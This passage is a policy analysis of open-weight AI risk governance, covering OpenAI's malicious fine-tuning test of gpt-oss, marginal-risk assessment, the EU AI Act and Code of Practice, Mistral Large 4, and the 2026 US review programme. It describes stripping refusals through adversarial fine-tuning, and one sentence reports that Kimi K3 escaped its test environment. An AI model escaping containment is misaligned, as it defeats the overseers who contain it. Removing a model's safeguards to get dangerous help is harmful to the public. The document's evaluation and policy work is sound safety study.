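where p is the chance of success in one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α is less than 1 when a model tends to repeat its failures. For example, if p is 10% and the attempts are independent (α = 1), twelve attempts solve 72% of challenges. If α is 0.5, they solve only 31%. For gpt-oss, the researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. They think this could be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system.

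### Why OpenAI judged the release acceptable

OpenAI justified the release by saying that the modified model stayed below the company's "High" capability level and that it added little to what existing open-weight models could do.

The High level comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its voluntary policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. No single test score defines the level. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that modified gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

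The comparison with o3 supports this conclusion because OpenAI had already placed o3 below High. In biology, however, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, which is not available to the public, as a proxy for what people could extract from the normal version by tricking it. That version is a sensible measure of capability but a poor guide to an attacker's actual alternatives, since anyone using the public o3 faces its refusals and OpenAI's monitoring. The gap to High may also have been small, because OpenAI had started treating its ChatGPT Agent product as High in biology in July 2025.

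The evidence on existing open models is more mixed. The researchers compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. Without a browser, ordinary gpt-oss scored close to another open model on most tests. The modified version was generally the most capable open model, and on TroubleshootingBench even ordinary gpt-oss was clearly ahead. But the researchers had not maliciously fine-tuned the other models and had mostly tested them without a browser, so those models' scores understate what an attacker could get from them. Allowing for this, it is plausible that gpt-oss adds only a little to what open models could already do, as OpenAI claims, though OpenAI did not measure the other models' worst case.

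OpenAI also benefited from timing. It had first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the testing. OpenAI cites their scores as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same weights would have looked like a larger advance.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned marginal risk into a method of assessment, limited to deliberate misuse. Their 25 authors include people from Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. They propose six steps for each kind of misuse:

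1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Marginal risk can differ greatly between kinds of misuse. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models let people with no expertise produce such images of a particular person, many of these models run on a phone, and the available defences are weak. The judgement about software flaws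 applied to models of that time and needs repeating as models improve.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They conclude that each of those six was insufficient on its own to show that open models had increased the risk, but they don't conclude that the studies were wrong.

OpenAI's test covers the attacker, the evidence and the uncertainties in detail, but it covers defences outside the model much less. Those defences may matter more than test scores if laboratory work is the hardest part of making a weapon. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be the main barrier to a biological attack, and that stronger defences may lie at later stages.

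OpenAI also chose a different baseline. In steps 2 and 3, the baseline is a world without open models, so the combined effect of all open models counts as added risk. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, so its baseline already includes their effect.

### When small additions accumulate

The main objection to marginal risk is that the baseline can rise with each release. Suppose a rule lets each new model score up to 4 points above the best existing open model on a test of dangerous knowledge. After five releases, the best open model could score 20 points higher, although every developer truthfully reported a small increase. Wallace and colleagues make the same point and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, so that a series of releases does not gradually reach High or beyond.

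One reply is that if an attacker can already download Kimi K2, withholding a similarly capable model deprives honest users of it and protects hardly anyone. This is a good argument about a single release, but a much weaker basis for law, because a regulator sets the rule for every developer and can affect the whole series of releases.

Defences may also improve between releases, so that a capability does less harm once it is widespread. Kapoor and colleagues include this possibility in step 5, and Wallace and colleagues call for broader investment in society's resilience to biological and cyber threats. But somebody has to build these defences, and the weights are available as soon as the model is released.

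OpenAI's approach also sets a ceiling. If no developer releases a model that reaches High capability after malicious fine-tuning, small increases from one release to the next can't add up to more than that. This is the most convincing reply to the objection, but it requires every developer to set a ceiling at about the same level. Under voluntary policies, the least cautious developer can keep raising the baseline against which the others measure what their own models add.

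A regulator could instead fix the baseline, for example at what people could do without any open model or with the models available on a certain date. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly allow comparisons with hypothetical situations. But a fixed baseline becomes less realistic each year.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends explicit triggers for evaluating what has changed. It reserves the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open models that exceed the best closed ones. This strictest tier would cover an open model that suddenly overtook the closed models, but not open models that improved gradually while staying just behind them.

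Even with a good baseline, marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to release a model. As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, their method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release. It also covers only known kinds of misuse.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang. It gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and methods, and a one-hour session with the paper's authors.

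The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including 9 of the highly urgent ones. It added training data on finding errors in protocols, replaced an outdated virology test and created TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols are not available online. It also tried a stronger way of running the model as an agent and reported more clearly which failures were refusals. These changes affected the substance of the test. For instance, gpt-oss led other open models most clearly on TroubleshootingBench.

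OpenAI did not adopt three of the urgent recommendations. One was to generate several answers and keep the best in all the tests, but the company expected little further gain from this. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, but OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a major gap.

For the third, the reviewers wanted to know how much an open model could add by answering the questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would reveal little. This is probably true of those questions, but it means OpenAI did not measure one of the main reasons an attacker might prefer an open model.

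OpenAI also limited what reviewers could propose. METR (2025), which made 17 recommendations, reports that each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and either elicit more dangerous capability from the model or add tests. Each also had to be feasible within 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain.

### Malicious fine-tuning as a legal duty

The UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step for open-weight releases. Whether a law should require it depends partly on cost. Based on the budget assumed for the attacker, a full test could require millions of dollars in computing, as well as specialists to assemble data and judge the results. That is affordable for a large company but usually not for a university.

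A cheaper requirement could still be useful. A law could require every developer above a certain size to test its model with refusals removed and a browser added, since these changes accounted for most of the biological improvement in gpt-oss. It could then require the full capability training only when the result comes close to a danger threshold. But gpt-oss may not be representative, because OpenAI had already trained it extensively with reinforcement learning, which left less room for further training to improve it. A model with less of this training might improve much more if an attacker trained it further, and the simpler test would miss that.

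The result also depends on how well the developer attacks its own model. OpenAI had an advanced training system, in-house biology data and the material it had used to train its research product. A developer that had weaker tools or made only a half-hearted attempt would probably get a lower score, which would make a release easier to justify. A regulator could reduce the incentive to test weakly by having a public institute or an accredited laboratory carry out the attack with a standard budget, although these bodies would need skills that are now concentrated in a few companies.

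Even a very good attack becomes outdated as methods improve. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools, and they note that software that divides work among several AI agents has improved results elsewhere. They did not try further large-scale training on the documents that had been filtered out. OpenAI describes its cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds. A law could require the modified model to stay well below the threshold, to leave room for later improvements, but there is little evidence on how large that margin should be. It could also require new tests after release. Governments and others who need to prepare would then have warning, but the developer still couldn't withdraw the weights.

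Someone also has to check the developer's work. For gpt-oss, OpenAI carried out the attack, chose the reviewers, set their terms and decided whether to release the model. SecureBio tested the modified model, but METR reviewed only the method. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, too late for the conference's reviewers to influence the release. To avoid helping attackers, Wallace and colleagues also withheld the modified weights and published only a general description of how they were trained. That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but it means outsiders can't repeat the test. A legal duty could give auditors the weights and training details in confidence, and let the regulator set the scope and deadline.

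### What other developers have published

In a March 2026 paper that surveyed ten model families, Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported a malicious fine-tuning test before release.

| Developer | Model family | Malicious fine-tuning test reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Yes, in a separate paper |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | None found |
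| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | None found |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-Nano | None found |
| Google | Gemma 3 | None found |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | None found |

Meta, Mistral and Moonshot were not among the ten developers, so only the general statement by Casper and colleagues covers them. The survey used models popular in October 2025, so it cannot show whether any of these companies ran such a test for a model released in 2026.

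Chae and colleagues examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About three-quarters had some safety-specific information, and 256 mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. But the safety sections often gave only general warnings that a model might produce harmful content, without saying how the developer had tested it or what kind of attack defeated its safeguards.

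Documents for Meta's and Google's models used more safety-related terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models, while the counts for DeepSeek's and Mistral's varied widely. Word counts are weak evidence of the quality of any testing. In these counts, the amount of documentation had almost no relation to a model's popularity, so user demand does not seem to be pushing developers to publish more. A regulator that wants comparable tests from all these developers will probably have to require them.

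## How the EU AI Act treats open-weight models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to test the most compute-intensive models for severe risks, whether or not they publish the weights. Developers of smaller models must provide documentation instead of running safety tests, and very little documentation is required if the model is open-source.

### Two tiers of duties

The duties fall on a model's provider, meaning the organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, which the European Commission says can be done through a download, an API, a cloud service or an app. An American or Chinese company that offers its weights to Europeans is therefore a provider, even if it charges nothing. However, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025),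 a law firm's comparison of the Commission's draft and final guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes distribution in the EU and another company brings the model in as part of a product, that other company may be the provider instead.

The lower tier covers all general-purpose AI models. The Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold for this category of 10^23 FLOP of training compute, for models that generate text or speech, or that turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. A model above the threshold may be too narrow to count, and a model below it may be general enough.

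The upper tier is for systemic-risk models, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total has such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as systemic-risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

| Duty | General-purpose model | Open-source model below the upper tier | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
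|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
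| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its equipment | No | No | Yes |

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Orrick notes that they need not retrain an old model where that isn't feasible, as long as they disclose and justify what is missing.

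A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model's training compute crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The provider may argue in the notification that the model does not belong in the upper tier, but it must prove this, and the duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument.

People who fine-tune someone else's model rarely become providers, because the guidelines require a very large modification for that. The Act also excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

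### What counts as open-source

To qualify for the exemption in the third column of the table, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and must not monetise the model. The provider must also publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists restrictions that disqualify a licence, among them a limit to research or non-commercial use and a ban on redistribution. Limits based on the number of users disqualify it too, which excludes Meta's Llama licences, because very large companies need separate permission from Meta. The final guidelines do allow one kind of restriction. According to Orrick, a licence may contain safety terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security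 or fundamental rights. A developer can therefore forbid weapons work without losing the exemption.

Under the Act's preamble, monetisation includes charging for a download and making money through technical support or through personal data, unless the data is used only to improve security or compatibility. Posting a model in an open repository doesn't by itself count as monetisation.

The exemption is based on the idea that publishing a model gives companies the information the documents would otherwise provide. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explains that companies building on a model need to understand what it can do, and that they can examine an open-source model themselves. Published weights do not reveal the training data, so the Act still requires a copyright policy and a data summary.

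The open-source exemption does not extend to dangerous capabilities, since publishing a model is no substitute for testing it. According to the preamble, the Commission also needs early notice when a developer plans to release a systemic-risk model as open-source, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out afterwards. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* adds that the Act treats the release strategy and the possible removal of safeguards as factors that can affect systemic risk. On that view, the same weights may be riskier when offered for download than when accessed through an API.

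### The Code of Practice and published weights

The Act describes the upper-tier duties in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Mistral signed while Meta refused. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code, and following it may reduce a fine. Orrick expects other providers to face more requests for information because they must show that their own methods are adequate.

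The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes several rounds of drafting, with comments from providers, civil society and independent experts, and mentions difficult trade-offs. The treatment of open weights is one place where these trade-offs are visible.

Most of the work before release is as feasible for an open developer as for a closed one. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Their evaluations must elicit the capabilities that realistic attackers could elicit. For published weights, this should mean testing the model with its refusals removed and probably after hostile fine-tuning, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But the Code lets developers choose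 the method and budget, so two developers could both claim to comply after testing their models with attacks of very different strength.

The Code's safeguard requirements are harder for developers of open-weight models to meet. Safeguards must be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (tricking a model past its refusals), and signatories must take the release strategy into account. Because refusals are so easy to remove from an open-weight model, its developer has to show either that the risk would be acceptable without them or that it removed the dangerous knowledge from the training data, which the Code lists as a possible measure.

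Another listed measure is staged access, which can include holding back the weights at first. Anthropic used a form of it for Claude Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities, by giving access only to vetted partners. A developer of open-weight models can use this measure only until it publishes the weights.

Signatories must protect a model's weights against theft only until they publish or securely delete them. A model that is less capable than one already available for download is exempt altogether. These limits are sensible because there is no need to steal weights that can be downloaded. Before publication, however, an open developer needs the same security as a closed one, because a thief could take the weights during testing, before the developer has decided whether release is safe.

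Developers of open-weight models can only partly monitor them after release. They can collect user feedback and incident reports, offer bug bounties, and watch code repositories, known malware and public forums, all of which the Code gives as examples. They can also log use of their own services, but not of downloaded copies. Outside researchers partly make up for this because they can study published weights without permission, whereas closed developers must arrange access for them.

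Incident reporting is limited in the same way. The deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved. A provider then has two days, for example, to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Attackers have no reason to say which model they used, so the developer of an open-weight model may learn of an incident from the press long after it happened, or never, and can comply fully with the deadline while reporting very little.

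Corrective action requires the most control over the model. If a risk is no longer acceptable, signatories must reduce it or, where necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do this only for its own service and download page, not for copies that people already have.

The Code also requires less outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe" to a reference model whose risks have already been found acceptable. The new model must create no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher on suitable quick tests, and have no known differences that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk. The developer must also know enough about the reference model, which the Code assumes if the developer built it.

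This is stricter than the marginal-risk comparison OpenAI used, because it does not allow each release to be slightly more dangerous than the last. It also gives an open developer little help with a first release. If a company has assessed a model behind its API and then wants to publish the same weights, the scores are identical, but the company could hardly call the download similarly safe, because it lacks the filters and users can retrain it. Another developer's open model might be a better reference, but the company cannot learn from the weights how that model was trained or what precautions its developer took.

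### Mistral Large 4

The French company Mistral released a preview of its Large 4 model through an API on 6 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the company published the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October, after three more weeks of training. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses roughly 50 billion at a time.

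Large 4 probably does not count as open-source under EU law, whichever tier it falls in. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the model's licence allows commercial use and further training, but anyone offering the model to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral. Restrictions of that kind disqualify a model from open-source status, so Mistral would have to provide the full documentation even if Large 4 fell below the upper tier.

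Mistral does not specify in its documents which tier that is, according to news.at. On its governance page for the previous model, Large 3, Mistral classifies it as a "General Purpose AI Model", which does little to identify the tier because every systemic-risk model is also a general-purpose one.

The available figures do allow a rough estimate. Mistral says it trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială*, relaying a CNBC report, gives the training time as two months. The Commission accepts estimates from hardware:

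training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Two months are about 5.2 × 10^6 seconds, and each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. If Mistral achieved 30% of that speed, the total is

3,800 × (5.2 × 10^6) × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That total is above the threshold, and the chips would only have needed to run at more than about 20% of peak speed to reach it. Orrick reports that the guidelines allow an error of 30% in such estimates, and even a total 30% lower would just exceed 10^25. The three extra weeks of training also count, because later training by the original provider is treated as part of the same model. The weakest assumption is that all the chips worked on Large 4 for the whole two months. If only half did, the total would be below the threshold.

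The other method uses the formula for training compute given earlier, which multiplies parameters in use by training tokens. With 49 to 52 billion parameters in use, Large 4 would reach 10^25 FLOP at about 32 to 34 trillion tokens. That many tokens is plausible for a current flagship model, since Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. Large 4 is therefore more likely than not to be above the threshold, but only Mistral's records could confirm it.

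Even then, Mistral could argue that Large 4 does not match the most advanced models. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the preview scored 38 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At least five Chinese open-weight models did better, with the best scoring 46.

The argument is weaker for cybersecurity. On a test of reproducing and then patching real software flaws, the preview scored 82%, the highest of the models compared. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, but both refused some of the tasks, so the ranking partly reflects refusals. On the two other tests in the same cyber index, Large 4 scored 51% and 16%, while Astra scored 63% and 37%. The Commission would have to decide whether strength in one dangerous skill is enough when the model is behind in most others.

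### What Mistral published about the risks

Before releasing the weights, Mistral had cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and state authorities test the model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. This is a sensible use of staged access, and it comes closer to an attacker's situation than testing the public preview would. The testers' findings about dangerous capabilities would be the most useful evidence for a regulator. UA.News' *Mistral releases Large 4 cybersecurity model* relays Mistral's view that the testing helped improve the model's performance, which is separate from those findings.

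As its safety figure at the release, Mistral reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from three public test sets, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mistral measured these rates itself, using the weights as published, without any attempt to remove the refusals.

According to news.at, Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted the safeguards accordingly. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports Mistral's warning that the API's protections do not automatically come with the weights, so anyone who runs the model must add their own. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said that access can't be fully restricted after release. He presented this partly as an advantage, because nobody can cut users off.

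If Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, its providers' duties began before the weights could be downloaded, because the API preview had already placed it on the market. If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the earlier risk assessment, the Code requires it to do a new assessment and send an updated report to the Commission's AI Office before releasing the changed model. Three weeks of training that improved cyber skills, followed by publication of the weights, looks like such a change. These reports can be confidential, so the public may not learn how Mistral justified the release.

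### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach the duties up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and order a provider to reduce a serious risk. As a last resort, it can order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

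An order to withdraw an open-weight model removes it only from the official source, so the Commission's best opportunity to act is before publication. The duty to notify provides that opportunity, although providers do not need the Commission's approval to release. Mistral released the weights 23 days after the preview, which is long enough for the Commission to ask questions but probably too short for a full independent evaluation unless it had prepared one beforehand.

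### Capable models below the line

One criticism of the Act is that it leaves out open models that are capable enough to be dangerous but took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b appears to be an example. OpenAI reported 2.1 million chip-hours of training, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP even if every chip ran at its full 16-bit speed. The Commission also counts certain computing used to generate training data, but unless that brought the total above 10^25 FLOP or the Commission designated the model, the Act did not require the malicious fine-tuning test that OpenAI ran.

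GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, most likely falls well below the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk. It uses 18 billion parameters at a time, so by the standard formula it would need about 93 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Yet it scored 42 on the general index, compared with 38 for Large 4, and both models scored 50 on the cyber index. If these figures are right, the Act may require systemic-risk testing of Large 4 but not of GLM-5.3-Flash, the stronger model.

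The open-source exemption is only a small part of this problem, because providers of closed models below the systemic-risk threshold don't have to test for systemic risks either. If the EU abolished the exemption, Z.ai would have to write more documentation, but it still wouldn't have to test whether its model could help with a cyberattack.

The Commission can designate capable models that fall below the threshold, and it must adjust the threshold as technology changes, but both processes are slow. The Commission may hear of a capable model only when its developer publishes it. Designation can then lead to reports and tests, but it can't undo the release of the weights. One of the criteria for designation also suits closed services better. The Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but people who download weights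 need not register. The Commission can rely on other criteria, such as test results, which are easy to obtain when the weights are public.

A lower threshold that applied only to open releases would give earlier warning. Anderljung and colleagues suggested something similar in 2023. Such a threshold would cover many harmless models, so a short notification and a basic capability test would be more proportionate than the full set of upper-tier duties.

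### Duties that open developers cannot fully meet

Critics on the other side say that the upper tier was written for companies that keep their weights private. They argue that if the Commission insisted on full monitoring, incident reporting and recall, it would in effect prohibit open release above 10^25 FLOP. Europeans would lose models that they can run on their own machines and that no foreign company can switch off, and network defenders would lose a tool. Mistral points out that closed models refuse some legitimate security work, and the near-zero scores of Astra and Opus 5.5 support this.

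The Code does not prohibit publishing the weights of a systemic-risk model. The duty to secure the weights ends when the developer publishes them, monitoring can rely on public sources, and safeguards have to be appropriate to how the developer releases the model. An open developer can comply if its assessment shows that the risk stays acceptable when others remove the safeguards and nobody can withdraw the model.

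If a model fails this test, the developer's inability to comply is a good reason not to publish the weights. A model should stay behind an API if its developer says it could manage a risk only by monitoring users and blocking some of them. This restriction does hurt honest users, but the risk is also real, and exempting open developers from the duty would leave other people to bear it.

The more serious difficulty is deciding how much risk is acceptable. Under the Code, each signatory sets its own criteria and justifies them to the AI Office. A cautious company might therefore withhold a model that a bolder one would release, and both would be following the Code. The Commission can challenge a company's criteria, but a challenge made after an open-weight model is published can't take the weights back from people who have already downloaded them.

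## The US review programme of 2026 and the exclusion of open models

The US federal government has no equivalent of the EU's testing duties. In 2026 it set up a voluntary programme in which developers give officials access to their most capable models before release. The first version of the programme covered only closed models.

### From monitoring to voluntary review

In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported to President Biden on models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect evidence of the risks, judge it against set thresholds and act if the risks grew. This advice depends on some public body being able to test new models soon after they appear.

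The Trump administration at first showed little interest in such testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes a sharp change in May 2026, when the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

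The order asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before public release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, but companies objected that this would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The order also provides early access for "trusted partners" so they can strengthen the computer security of critical infrastructure. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the government has classified its cyber benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but shares the threshold with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

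The signed order rules out mandatory government approval of AI models, although some officials had compared the planned programme to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the order's statement that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause covers publishing and distributing models as well as developing them, so it also protects open releases.

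The government has other ways to apply pressure, however. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality. The company restored access after working with the government on security. Such pressure works on a company that can switch its model off, but it would have had much less effect if Anthropic had published the weights.

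### The August briefing and what followed

On 4 August the White House showed its framework for the reviews to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, although the framework does not clearly define either term. The framework also states explicitly that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

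For a covered model, the developer limits its employees' access during the 30 days, keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it. Officials from several parts of the government take part in the review and have encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

None of this requires the developer to keep the model closed afterwards. Until publication, an open model's weights are on the developer's own servers, and the developer can restrict access to them in the same way. The secure storage and the month's delay might be expensive for a small company, but this applies equally to open and closed models and is a reason to set the threshold carefully.

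Officials said at the same briefing that they might include open-weight models later (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). On 12 August WIRED reported that the White House would add open models once they reached frontier level. *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian account of the plan, puts that level at GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July, and notes that the government had not yet published any criteria.

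The public cannot tell whether the White House has made this change. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished and that neither the government nor the companies had to disclose a review's results or who had taken part. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra.

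The secrecy is a particular problem for open developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that most of them were left out of the preview, so they may not know whether their next model qualifies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that the government might have good reasons to classify its benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the programme works. This distinction is sensible because publishing the benchmark might help developers train for the test or show attackers what to try, whereas publishing the definition of which models are covered carries neither risk.

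One alternative is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan argues that oversight should happen where people can see and question it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

### The testing centre and the White House Accord

The government's main civilian testing body is a small centre in the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after Trump told the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget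 is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

Critics fear that the White House could now suppress or soften the centre's findings, while others hope the closer connection will bring the centre more money and influence. The centre's silence matters especially for open models because it can test them without anyone's permission. In 2025 it published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The NTIA's advice to monitor open models depended on such tests, and users can act on the results only if the centre publishes them.

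On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists controls on models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and a separate internal team to check that these controls work.

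The Accord does not appear to distinguish open models from closed ones. That could make it broader than the review programme, since Meta and Nvidia both publish weights. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could examine an open model before Meta released it, but the controls on deployment would not apply to downloaded copies. The administration has not said how it will check compliance, and no Chinese developer signed.

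Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its report, due within 120 days, is to cover standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The report could settle the position of open models.

### Kimi K3

A week before the August briefing, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that developers anywhere may use, copy, modify and distribute the model.

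Axios reported that K3 was cheaper than the leading American models and just about as good. That is a journalist's summary of its general ability, and there is little public evidence on how much K3 would help an attacker. Cybersecurity researchers found that K3 escaped from its test environment, though it did not break into anybody else's system. Mistral's comparison of refusal rates covered K3 only with its refusals in place.

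Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

K3 revived an argument within the administration about banning Chinese open models. Axios reported in July that some officials had already tried to introduce restrictions that would amount to a ban. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who said such restrictions would expose American weaknesses without stopping China's progress. In the United States, people concerned about competition worried about companies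 that had come to rely on cheap Chinese models.

The review programme would not have covered Moonshot's Kimi K3 even if it had included open models. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that the programme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The programme relies on companies that want good relations with the US government, and Moonshot has little reason to submit its model. This is a good reason not to expect the programme to control Chinese models, but it is not a reason to exclude American open models.

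### What a lag of four to seven months means

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, reverse-engineering code and breaking into web applications. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, cites the 2026 estimate for Chinese models in particular.

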